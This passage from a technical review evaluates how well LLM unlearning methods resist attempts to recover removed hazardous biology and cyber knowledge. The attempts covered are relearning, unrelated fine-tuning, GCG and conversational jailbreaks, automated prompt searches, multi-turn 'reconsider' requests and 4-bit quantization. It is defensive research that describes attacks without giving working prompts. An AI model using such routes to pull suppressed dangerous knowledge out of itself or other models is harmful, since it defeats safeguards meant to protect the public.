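| Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
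| After relearning | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| After unrelated fine-tuning (three datasets) | 0.60, 0.70, 0.53 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.36 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.90 |

As on Llama, NPO does better under relearning, by ten points, and RMU does better under unrelated fine-tuning, by an average of 27 points. The NPO model still answers 69% of the questions after relearning, so it has not resisted much.

On Qwen, fine-tuning on one of the unrelated datasets brought NPO's accuracy to 0.70, the same as relearning within the margin of error. Testing NPO only by relearning would have found its worst score, but would not have shown that an ordinary customer could produce the same score by accident.

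Fan and colleagues' analogy with deliberate attacks and ordinary changes of circumstances doesn't explain why the two families swap ranks. Part of the reason may be how much each method damages the model. RMU's block acts on hazardous text, which mathematics problems don't contain. RMU also left Qwen able to solve 90% of the GSM8K problems, so there was little to relearn and fine-tuning would have changed the weights little. After NPO, the model could solve none of them, so fine-tuning had to rebuild its ability to write and reason, and may have restored its knowledge of biology in the process.

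How much a method damages the model may matter, but two results show that it can't be the only factor. The TAR model also lost much of its ability to write, yet its unlearning held up better than RMU's under unrelated fine-tuning. On Zephyr-7B, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that RMU's unlearning wore off faster than NPO's when they fine-tuned on GSM8K or on a news-classification dataset.

The "unrelated" datasets may also differ in how they affect the model. NPO's three scores on Qwen differ by 17 points, although none of the datasets is about biology. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), sentence structure affects relearning more consistently than topic does. Its experiments, mainly on TOFU, compared fine-tuning data that shared a topic with the forget set against data that shared its sentence patterns. In the unlearned model, data with similar sentence patterns produced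 updates close to those from training on the forget set itself. If the same holds for WMDP, a harmless dataset written in the style of the test could undo more unlearning than a dataset on a neighbouring subject. However, TOFU's facts about invented authors all follow a few question patterns, so sentence structure may matter more there than it would for biology.

Image classifiers can also recover forgotten information without being retrained on it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied image classifiers because they could control exactly which examples the model had seen. After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100% across a wide variety of unlearning methods.

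In these cases the attack data can't have supplied the answers. For relearning, the warning from Feng and colleagues about re-teaching still applies.

### Adversarial prompts and the hardened methods

Under enhanced GCG, the divergence-based methods did better than the representation-based ones, though Fan and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to lost fluency. Results for the refusal-based methods varied widely. ELM failed almost completely, as it had under Che and colleagues' fine-tuning, while IDK+AP was barely affected. Like NPO, IDK+AP had lost much of its general ability, which may explain its resistance.

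Across the twelve methods, resistance to adversarial prompts tracked resistance to relearning more closely than it tracked resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues explain that the prompt search and relearning both target the forgotten subject, so both look for the worst case. If that is right, a developer could use a relearning test that takes little compute as a rough guide to how well a method would resist adversarial prompts.

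Damage to the models could also produce this correlation. A model that writes badly would resist adversarial prompts and might also resist 100 short steps of relearning, but 250 longer steps of fine-tuning on unrelated data would give it time to recover. The twelve methods also provide fewer than twelve independent cases, because NPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM share a forget loss, and RMU, RMU+LAT and TAR partly share one.

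The hardened methods gave the most encouraging results. Adding either SAM, which came from work on relearning, or IRM, which came from work on unrelated fine-tuning, made NPO more resistant to both attacks and to adversarial prompts. Fan, Jia and colleagues had already reported that flattening the forget loss helps against adversarial prompts.

RMU+LAT was the exception. Fan and colleagues think latent adversarial training protects only against the small activation changes used in training. To check, they plotted how the forget loss changes as the weights of RMU+LAT and TAR move away from their unlearned values. The loss surface around TAR was much smoother. This fits the idea that a flat region makes unlearning harder to undo, but the two models differ in many other ways. TAR's text was also much worse than RMU's on the open-ended tests, so some of its resistance may again come from damage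 to the model.

### How the overall ranking works

The revised version of the paper combines three attacks in a single ranking. For each method m and attack a, Fan and colleagues take the gap between the accuracy after the attack and the accuracy before it:

Δₐ(m) = accuracy after attack a − accuracy after unlearning

They order the twelve methods by this gap, with the smallest gap first, and repeat this for relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and adversarial prompts. A method's overall place depends on its average rank:

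R(m) = (rank under relearning + rank under unrelated fine-tuning + rank under prompts) / 3

Quantization is not part of the average. The hardened methods generally rise in this ranking, with RMU+LAT again the exception.

An average of ranks is easy to read and keeps one extreme value from dominating, but it discards the size of every difference. Under the best tampering attack in Che and colleagues' results, TAR's accuracy rose by 8 points, RMU's by 31 and RMU+LAT's by 32. These methods would rank 1, 2 and 3, so the 23-point gap between TAR and RMU would count the same as the one-point gap between RMU and RMU+LAT. On Qwen, NPO and RMU would tie across the two kinds of fine-tuning because each wins once, although RMU's win is almost three times as large.

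A method can also have a small gap because it unlearned little in the first place. The original Llama model, which has unlearned nothing, rose by one point under Che and colleagues' tampering attacks, so it would come first in the list above. Fan and colleagues' robustness ranking has a similar problem. IDK+AP ranks above DPO, so a reader who saw only that ranking could choose it over DPO, even though it ranks last of the twelve methods on forgetting and general ability combined.

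The ranking doesn't include general ability, so a method can rank higher by breaking the model. It also gives the three attacks equal weight, whichever ones concern the developer. Only the adversarial prompts matter to a developer who keeps the model's weights private and offers no fine-tuning. Methods that resist relearning also tend to resist adversarial prompts, so two of the three scores partly measure the same thing, which favours the divergence-based methods.

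Rankings of unlearning methods are unstable in other studies too. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) combined nine methods and three benchmarks in one framework with 16 measures. SimNPO and RMU performed strongly, which matches Fan and colleagues' choice of the best method in each of those two families, but the paper's conclusion warns of "significant sensitivities in ranking".

### Forgetting or damage in NPO

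Among the unhardened methods, NPO has the strongest evidence of a change deeper than suppression. It resisted relearning on two models, and in Łucki and colleagues' experiments every attack except the logit lens recovered less knowledge from it than from RMU.

The Qwen results weaken that claim in two ways. The NPO model solves none of the GSM8K problems, so it is badly broken and may do poorly on biology questions for reasons unrelated to biology. More directly, fine-tuning on datasets without any biology raised its biology accuracy to between 0.53 and 0.70. Training on one of these datasets could teach the model to choose among listed options again, but not which option is right. At 0.70, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know must know about 60% of the answers, so unlearning had left those facts in the weights.

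NPO may have removed a small share of the knowledge. On Qwen, the RMU model's accuracy reached 0.79, while the NPO model's best was 0.70. Measured from the chance level of 0.25, the NPO model recovered about five sixths as much as the RMU model (0.45 against 0.54). The missing sixth could be removed knowledge, or damage that a short run of fine-tuning had not yet repaired. The Zephyr results favour damage or a hard-to-undo block over removal, because Łucki and colleagues fully recovered the NPO model's biology knowledge once they used 1,000 ordinary biology examples.

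As with TAR, a cleaner test would repair the model by mixing weights until NPO and RMU matched on GSM8K, and then run the attacks. If NPO kept its ten-point lead under relearning, the unlearning itself would explain it. If the lead vanished, the resistance would have been a side effect of damage that made the model unusable. The only NPO models that Fan and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-14B were this damaged.

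## Prompt attacks across two models and several turns

Most people who use a language model can only type prompts, without access to its weights or a fine-tuning service. Four studies from 2026 attacked several unlearning methods through the input alone. One of their attacks, the enhanced GCG that Łucki and colleagues designed, is a partial exception, because searching for the attack string requires gradients from the unlearned model and a copy of the original model for comparison.

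### Five methods on Llama and Zephyr

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, applied RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. OrthoGrad, which is new to these comparisons, removes the part of each forget-set update that would interfere with a small retain set. Diamant and colleagues used unlearned weights released by other researchers for ELM on both models and for RMU, NPO and SimNPO on Zephyr. They tuned the rest themselves, aiming for a sharp fall in WMDP score with little loss on MMLU.

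Besides the usual scores, the WMDP++ benchmark includes worst-case accuracy under three attacks and accuracy on "boundary" questions, which cover safe topics close to the forbidden ones. The attacks are enhanced GCG, Crescendo and dialogue injection. Crescendo is a scripted conversation that moves step by step towards the forbidden subject, and dialogue injection places an invented conversation with a compliant assistant before the question. Each attack ends with an ordinary WMDP question, and the most probable of the four letters counts as the answer.

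Diamant and colleagues also tried PAIR, in which another language model writes the attacking text, but dropped it because some of the prefixes stated or hinted at the answer. They could filter out the ones that stated it, but the hints still steered the model towards the right option, so a gain in accuracy no longer showed that the model had kept the knowledge. Che and colleagues had kept PAIR but required one string to work on every question, and a hint about one question doesn't help with the next.

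The table gives the biology results in percent. The recovered shares follow from the accuracies, and Diamant and colleagues do not report them.

| | No attack | Strongest of three attacks | Recovered share | MMLU | MMLU biology | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | n/a | n/a | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 7% | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 44% | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
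| Llama, NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 62% | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 79% | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 84% | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | n/a | n/a | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 14% | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 70% | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 65% | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | none | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
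| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 47% | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO scored 25.0% and 26.1% before the attacks, and 28.1% and 60.1% after them. General damage to the model can't explain the difference, because SimNPO had lost slightly more on MMLU than RMU, yet the attacks recovered about four fifths of what it had suppressed.

Nearly all of this recovery came from GCG. Crescendo and dialogue injection left all five methods on Llama between 24.7% and 25.9%, about chance. Across the ten unlearned models, these two text-only attacks raised biology accuracy by more than two points only once, when Crescendo brought ELM on Zephyr to 54.1% and beat GCG. An attacker without the weights would therefore have seen little difference between RMU and SimNPO on Llama, unless someone with the weights had published a working GCG string.

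The scoring may understate how well the two conversational attacks work. They are designed to get past a model's refusal to write something harmful, but the test takes the most probable letter as the answer, so the model has no chance to refuse.

### How much of RMU's resistance is real

Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU is far more robust than the other methods, but there is direct reason to doubt this on Zephyr, where an earlier attack on the same model recovered much more. Łucki and colleagues had used enhanced GCG on the RMU model released by Li and colleagues and brought it to 53.9%, a recovered share of 70%. Diamant and colleagues ran the public code for the same attack on that model and reached 36.4%, a recovered share of 14%. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from how each group ran the attack. Diamant and colleagues mention that the search is sensitive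 to its starting point and ran it in two stages for that reason.

The RMU model on Llama scored only 40.2% on MMLU, down from 60.1%. Che and colleagues' RMU model, also built on Llama 3, had lost only five points. Fan and colleagues also ran enhanced GCG on a Llama 3 model and got the opposite result, with RMU more vulnerable than the divergence-based methods.

The cybersecurity results show more clearly how damage to a model can look like resistance to attacks. Llama unlearned with RMU scored 26.6% on WMDP-Cyber both before and after the attacks, but it also scored only 23.0% on MMLU, so it had lost its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

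The original models scored only 44.4% (Llama) and 41.8% (Zephyr) on WMDP-Cyber, less than 20 points above guessing. On Llama, GCG raised SimNPO's score from 27.6% to 38.7% and OrthoGrad's from 27.6% to 40.0%. NPO had lowered the score by only about eight points, and GCG restored about two thirds of that. On Zephyr, GCG raised no method's score by more than ten points.

### A worst case below the ordinary case

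SimNPO on Zephyr has a worst-case biology accuracy of 41.4%, lower than the 45.6% it scored with no attack. A true worst case would be at least 45.6%, since an attacker can always ask the plain question, but Diamant and colleagues take the maximum over only the three attacks. All three lowered this model's score, perhaps because the added text interfered with a model that was still answering fairly well. The same thing happened in cybersecurity, where the score went from 34.0% to 33.5%.

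The true worst case is at least 45.6%. This model had not unlearned much even before any attack, when it kept about half of the original model's margin over chance. That probably also explains why it did best on the boundary questions, with 67%.

### Safe questions next to the forbidden ones

Li and colleagues had already found that their method damaged models' knowledge of introductory virology. Diamant and colleagues used boundary questions to test for such damage closer to the forget set. They had GPT-5.2 find 25 topics in the WMDP questions for each subject, then write four safe questions on each topic, for a total of 100 per subject. The biology questions cover areas such as mechanisms, evolutionary history and diagnosis.

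With RMU, Llama's accuracy on the biology set fell from 100% to 26%, which is chance, and Zephyr's fell from 98% to 47%. The Zephyr result is more informative because the model lost only about one point on MMLU and three on MMLU's biology subjects, so an evaluation that relied on MMLU would have found almost no side effects. Llama with ELM shows the same pattern in cybersecurity, where it lost six points on MMLU and 59 on the boundary questions.

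With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points. The set is large enough to detect a collapse, which is all Diamant and colleagues claim it can do, but too small to tell RMU's 26% on Llama apart from SimNPO's 29%.

The quality of the questions is a bigger worry than their number. Llama answered all 100 biology questions correctly before unlearning, yet it scored only 74.7% on MMLU's high-school and college biology. Questions meant for experts should not be easier than school biology. GPT-5.2 may have written right answers that are easy to recognise from their wording, so part of the drop could come from Llama losing the ability to spot such cues. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

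### Passages and solved questions in the prompt

Diamant and colleagues also tested whether putting biology material before the test question would bring back the suppressed knowledge. In one version they used passages from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. In the other they used question-answer pairs from MMLU's biology subjects, the boundary set or WMDP itself. The WMDP pairs imitate a user who already knows part of the forbidden subject and wants more. They present the passage results only as graphs and base their conclusions on the question-answer pairs.

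Solved questions recovered no biology knowledge on Zephyr or Llama after unlearning with RMU, NPO, SimNPO or OrthoGrad. They often lowered scores, and SimNPO on Zephyr fell from 45.6% to about 27%. On Llama, SimNPO scored exactly 24.67% (314 of 1,273 questions) with each of the three sources of solved questions, and RMU got the same score with two of them. The most likely reason is that the models gave the same letter every time. Hazardous text early in the prompt should trigger RMU's distortion, which would have this effect.

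The accuracy of ELM on Zephyr, by contrast, rose from 26.6% to 39.7% with solved WMDP questions, 47.1% with boundary questions and 55.8% with MMLU biology. The last figure is above the 54.1% that the benchmark lists as this model's worst case, because that score leaves out attacks that use solved questions. Surprisingly, the least related material raised accuracy the most. Solved questions on ordinary biology may draw the model out of the novice role that ELM trained into it without triggering that role, though nobody has tested this. The solved questions did not supply the answers, because the original Zephyr did slightly worse with them than without them.

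Putting solved questions in the prompt also restored ELM's safe knowledge on Zephyr. Its boundary score rose from 28% to 77% after WMDP question-answer pairs and to 93% after other solved boundary questions. So this knowledge, too, was largely suppressed rather than lost, at least in this model. The same pairs did not help on Llama.

### Asking again, and talking first

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether ordinary, non-adversarial conversation can undo unlearning. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, with WMDP as the target. They trained gradient ascent (GA) and NPO models with and without a retain loss, and used RMU models that others had released.

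In the first experiment, the model answers a question, and the user either just asks it to reconsider or tells it that the answer was wrong. In one version of the second case, the model must then choose from the other three options. In the second experiment, the model goes through five turns of questions and feedback before the test question. The five questions come from WMDP or from sociology, and are either multiple-choice or open-ended. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent. The GA and NPO results are for the versions that add ordinary training on retain data.

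| | First answer | After a request to reconsider | Second choice, when the first was wrong (chance 33) | After five turns, best of four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 | 73.9 |
| Llama, GA | 25.7 | 48.0 | 66.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.4 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 31.7 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 28.6 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 55.3 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, GA | 25.5 | 32.7 | 59.8 | 32.9 |
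| Zephyr, NPO | 25.5 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 29.2 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

The request to reconsider is the most striking case because it gives the model no information. It doubled NPO's accuracy on Llama, a recovered share of 66%. On Zephyr, the recovered share was about 30%.

Telling the model that its answer was wrong is a less realistic attack, since the user must already know that it was wrong, but it is a good test of what the weights still hold. The GA model on Llama got a quarter of the questions right at first, then two thirds of the rest when it had to choose again. Being told that one option is wrong can't teach it which of the other three is right.

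However, unlearning had damaged these GA and NPO models well beyond biology. Before any conversation, they all scored about chance on MMLU, between 23% and 30%, against 57.4% for the original Llama and 55.2% for the original Zephyr. A second try may have brought back their general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The biology must still have been in the weights for this to work, but the results are weak evidence about a version of NPO that leaves the model usable.

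RMU held up in both experiments. Pan and Wang attribute part of this to rigidity. When they told the Llama model unlearned with RMU that its answer was wrong, it changed the answer in only 18% of cases, while the original model nearly always did. Raising the learning rate for GA and NPO led to the same trade-off, since stronger unlearning left less to recover but also made the models stop reacting to corrections. The forced second choice avoids this problem, and there RMU was near chance on both models. So RMU does block these questions, though these experiments don't show what its weights still contain.

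After five turns about WMDP questions, RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 55.2% to 23.0% on Llama and from 54.3% to about 25% on Zephyr. Five turns about sociology did not lower it. So a user who asks a few questions about dangerous pathogens and then changes the subject would find the model useless for the rest of the conversation. This looks like the distortion of later tokens that Łucki and colleagues described.

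For GA and NPO, five turns of conversation raised accuracy by at most about ten points. On Llama, the request to reconsider had recovered much more. The two attacks had closer results on Zephyr, where GA gained at least as much from the conversation as from the request to reconsider, and NPO gained slightly less. The format of the earlier questions mattered more than their subject on Zephyr, where multiple-choice questions about sociology helped more than open questions about biology. Recovery was somewhat stronger when five fixed solved questions replaced the conversation, up to 37.9% for NPO on Zephyr, but only when the examples were multiple-choice.

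### Automated searches for a prompt that works

Two further studies had a second language model write and improve the prompts. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the plain question, has the attacking model rewrite it, keeps the rewrites that bring the target model closest to the right answer, and repeats, using up to 4,220 prompts per question. An attack succeeds if at least one prompt draws out the answer. The study tested six unlearning methods on 100 WMDP-Bio questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and seven on TOFU with a much smaller Llama model. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for the five methods tested on both.

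| | WMDP-Bio, plain question | WMDP-Bio, after the search | TOFU, plain question | TOFU, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 25 | 60 | 4.8 | 36.3 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 33 | 2.0 | 60.0 |
| GradDiff | 21 | 31 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| IDK | 32 | 93 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| DPO with refusals | 28 | 69 | 0.0 | 22.0 |

The 93% for IDK is too high to be recovered knowledge, because Che and colleagues measured the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 70% on WMDP-Bio, and unlearning can't have added to that. Two features of the design can inflate the score. Over thousands of attempts, a model that knows nothing but changes its answer with the wording will eventually choose the right letter. The attacking model also sees the correct answer while it writes its prompts. Its instructions forbid it to pass the answer on, but in one published TOFU example, about where an invented author grew up, the successful prompt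 names the city. Diamant and colleagues dropped PAIR because of this problem. Rybak and colleagues report no run on a model that had never learned the material, which would have shown how large the effect is.

NPO and SimNPO swap ranks between the two benchmarks. Rybak and colleagues note that the two methods had similar relearning curves on WMDP but very different success rates under the search, and conclude that relearning does not predict how well a method resists prompts. Fan and colleagues had found that the two kinds of resistance were correlated across twelve methods. One pair of methods is weak evidence against that, especially with this scoring.

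In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues used a similar search with eight styles of prompt, including role-play, appeals to authority and requests to complete a text. They ran it on a three-billion-weight Llama model that had been trained to forget two TOFU authors using NPO, SimNPO, RMU or AltPO. AltPO trains the model towards plausible alternative answers. The attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are too close to rank, since the test has only 40 questions.

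These rates depend on a language model that scores each answer from 0 to 1, with a low threshold of 0.2 for counting an answer as a leak. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and found that the model had misjudged three. In two of them, it had counted invented facts as leaks, including wrong occupations for an author's parents, which scored 0.74. Like *REBEL*, this study doesn't include a comparison with a model that was never trained on the authors, which would also confidently invent facts.

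Plain questions in seven other languages produced only 33 leaks in 1,116 answers. Gupta and colleagues measured these leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, a different measure from the one they used for the English attacks. If the references were in English, word overlap would miss correct answers in another script, which may be why Arabic, Hindi and Japanese show no leaks.

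## Quantization and its dependence on the benchmark

Many people who download a language model quantize it, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so that it fits on a smaller machine. If quantization brings back unlearned knowledge, these users could undo the unlearning without meaning to.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

A 4-bit number has 16 possible values and an 8-bit number has 256. Quantization software spreads that many levels over the range of a block of weights and replaces each weight with the nearest level. If the weights run from −1 to 1 and the levels are evenly spaced, the gap between neighbouring levels is 2/15 (about 0.133) at 4 bits and 2/255 (about 0.008) at 8 bits.

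Now suppose that unlearning moves one weight from 0.350 to 0.354.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.350 | 0.354 |
| 8 bits | 0.349 | 0.357 |
| 4 bits | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At 8 bits, the weight's values before and after unlearning round to neighbouring levels, so the model keeps a trace of the change. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.333 and the change is lost, because a weight has to pass 0.400 to round up to the next level, 0.467. If this happens to nearly all the weights, the 4-bit version of the unlearned model is almost the same as the 4-bit version of the original, which still has the knowledge.

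A few small changes survive quantization. A weight that moves from 0.399 to 0.403 crosses the boundary between two levels and moves up a whole level. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a move of 0.004 has about a 3% chance of crossing one at 4 bits and a 51% chance at 8 bits.

### The first finding, on news articles and novels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed this mechanism in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (October 2024) and gave the first detailed evidence for it. (The NPO paper has a different Zhang as its first author.) They point out that unlearning changes weights very little. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is 0.00001 in experiments on MUSE, while it peaked at 0.0003 in Llama-3-8B's original training. The retain loss also keeps the weights close to where they started.

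Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each in three versions: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. They used the models MUSE provides, Llama-2-7B trained on BBC news articles and ICLM-7B trained on the Harry Potter novels. Across the four versions that used the retain set, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues give no average for 8 bits, saying only that those models performed much like the full-precision ones. Their published scores support this. Dividing each forget-set score by the original model's score and averaging the results gives about 23% at both full precision and 8 bits.

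The 83% is measured against the original model at 4 bits, and rounding to 4 bits lowers that model's scores too. For gradient ascent on the novels, for example, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 13% to 89%, where the 89% is a share of what the original model could recite at 4 bits. As a share of what it could recite at full precision, the figure is 76%. The average over all four versions and both datasets is about 62% when measured against full precision. This is a better guide to how much of the original ability a user would get back than the 83%, which would give the impression that rounding had almost erased the difference between the unlearned model and the original.

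The table shows one of the four versions, NPO with the drift penalty, on the novels. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Verbatim recall of the novels | Knowledge of the novels | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original, 4 bits | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels, full precision | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Retrained without the novels, 4 bits | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
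| NPO, full precision | 12.4 | 13.7 | 35.1 |
| NPO, 8 bits | 11.7 | 11.2 | 23.4 |
| NPO, 4 bits | 70.9 | 34.2 | 50.4 |

At 4 bits, the NPO model scores close to the 4-bit original in every column. Its retained knowledge rises from 35.1 to 50.4 because rounding reverses both the forgetting and the damage from unlearning. Verbatim recall is the clearest evidence of recovery, since a model that never saw the novels scores 13.6 on it. The knowledge score of 34.2 is weaker evidence because it is only ten points above that model's.

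More elaborate rounding methods did not help. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to reduce rounding errors, but on the news articles the same version of NPO had knowledge scores of 52.0 with AWQ and 51.1 with GPTQ, compared with 53.7 with simple rounding and 36.6 at full precision. Gradient ascent without a retain loss scored 0.0 at every precision, but it had also reduced retained knowledge to 0.0.

The proposed remedy, SURE, uses a learning rate ten times as high so that more of the changes survive rounding. To limit the damage, it updates only the 1% to 10% of the network's parts where the forget loss has the steepest gradients. On the novels, SURE cut the 4-bit verbatim recall of the NPO model in the table from 70.9 to 16.1. Its knowledge score did not improve (36.9 with SURE, 34.2 without), and its retained knowledge dropped from 50.4 to 34.9. With gradient ascent and ordinary retain training,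 SURE held both forget scores below 5 at 4 bits, but the model's score on TriviaQA, a factual quiz, fell from 6.7 to 0.0 even before rounding. Zhang and colleagues describe SURE as a first attempt that is highly sensitive to its settings.

### Later tests

Fan and colleagues quantized NPO and RMU models on two benchmarks, MUSE and WMDP. The MUSE figures are knowledge scores from 0 to 100 on the novels. The WMDP figures are accuracies, and MMLU measures retained ability.

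| | Forget set: full | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained: full | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE Books, NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| MUSE Books, RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| WMDP-Bio, NPO | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| WMDP-Bio, RMU | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The result for NPO on the novels agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding. RMU's forget score fell at 4 bits, but its retained knowledge also fell by more than half, so the lower forget score mostly reflects a model that had become worse at answering questions about anything, rather than better unlearning.

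Zhang and colleagues had seen the reverse when they tried RMU on the novels. At full precision their RMU model scored 0.0 on both forgotten and retained knowledge, and 4-bit rounding raised these scores to 29.3 and 41.8. RMU+LAT behaved in the same way. The two groups had evidently tuned RMU very differently, since Fan and colleagues' model was useful until rounding broke it, while Zhang and colleagues' model was already broken at full precision. Whether RMU survives quantization on MUSE therefore depends on which RMU model is tested.

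Quantization did not noticeably change either method's accuracy on WMDP. If rounding had restored the original Llama model, accuracy would have returned to about 0.70, so this is a clear negative result, at least for multiple-choice questions. The result also held on Qwen2.5-14B, where NPO scored 0.36 before and after quantization and RMU fell from 0.32 to 0.29.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested their own method, LUNAR, under quantization. LUNAR trains the model so that its activations on forget-set questions resemble those it has when it says it cannot answer. It changes one weight matrix in each of a few chosen layers. The forget set came from PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts that the models first learn by fine-tuning. The score, from 0 to 1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

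| | LUNAR, full precision | LUNAR, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.012 | 0.000 |

Shen and colleagues found 8-bit rounding ineffective and left it out of the table. They call the rise on Llama2-7B marginal, and it is much smaller than the rises Zhang and colleagues found, though on a different benchmark. Shen and colleagues also had gradient ascent and NPO models trained on PISTOL, but they quantized only the LUNAR models. They give no retained scores after rounding, so Qwen2-7B's drop to 0.000 could reflect a loss of general ability, as with RMU on the novels.

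Two other groups report similar resistance for their own methods. *KUDA* (2026) describes a representation-based method that showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits on MUSE or WMDP, though 4-bit rounding reduced its general ability somewhat. For the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for forgotten knowledge on the news articles rose 9.4 points to 28.8 at 4 bits. This is still below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a 4-bit model retrained without those articles.

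### The size of the weight change

If Zhang and colleagues' explanation is right, larger or more concentrated changes should survive rounding. SURE's lower recall at 4 bits fits this, and Shen and colleagues give the same reason for LUNAR's resistance. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) also found that updating all the weights often produces changes too small to survive at 4 bits. They instead put all of the unlearning into LoRA's added weights, which forces the changes to be larger.

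LoRA might not help if the software rounds the added weights separately. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) simulated 4-bit rounding of the added weights in a model unlearned with gradient ascent, and accuracy on the TOFU forget set rose from 0.028 to 0.262. The rise did not appear at 4 bits when the added weights were first merged into the model. These results are weak evidence, though, because every method in the paper's main comparison scored exactly 0.000 at 8 bits, including an NPO model that had scored 0.636 at full precision. Mild rounding should not remove knowledge that unlearning left in place, so the 8-bit simulation probably broke the models or the measurement.

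Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different account. They treat rounding as a push that moves all the weights W by some amount Δ, and approximate its effect on the loss as

L(W + Δ) ≈ L(W) + g·Δ + ½ Δ·HΔ

where g is the slope of the loss at W and H is its curvature. If unlearning ends in a narrow valley of the forget loss, where the curvature is high, even a modest push takes the model out of it. Their remedy rounds the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that training finds a wider valley, and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news articles, it improved the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to eight points over SURE. They also report that quantization raises the retained share of knowledge from 13% to 54%, but this is not an independent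 replication, because their unlearned models have the same scores as Zhang and colleagues'. The two percentages match the averages of Zhang and colleagues' verbatim-recall scores on the news articles.

The scores after rounding favour Zhang and colleagues' account. On the news articles, all four versions with a retain loss ended close to the 4-bit original, with forget scores of 50.1 to 53.7 (original 54.4) and retained scores of 45.8 to 48.8 (original 48.2), as expected if most weights had rounded back to their old values. A model knocked out of a narrow valley could have ended up anywhere nearby. A more direct test would add random noise as large as the rounding error to an unlearned model. The noise should restore the knowledge if the valley is the problem, but not if the knowledge returns because old and new weights round to the same level.

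### Trained-in content, and lost ability

Fan and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to quantization depends on both the benchmark and the unlearning objective, and that removing particular content, as in MUSE, is less stable than removing WMDP knowledge. One reason might be that models learn the MUSE content in fine-tuning and the WMDP knowledge in pretraining.

Results on Zhang and colleagues' second benchmark, RWKU, are evidence against this, because they show that rounding can also bring back knowledge from pretraining. In RWKU, models have to forget famous people they know from pretraining. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about these people from 76.4 to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3, recovering about 44% of the drop. The recovered share was about 43% for a refusal-based method and 16% for NPO. LUNAR's results on PISTOL suggest that fine-tuned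 content doesn't always return.

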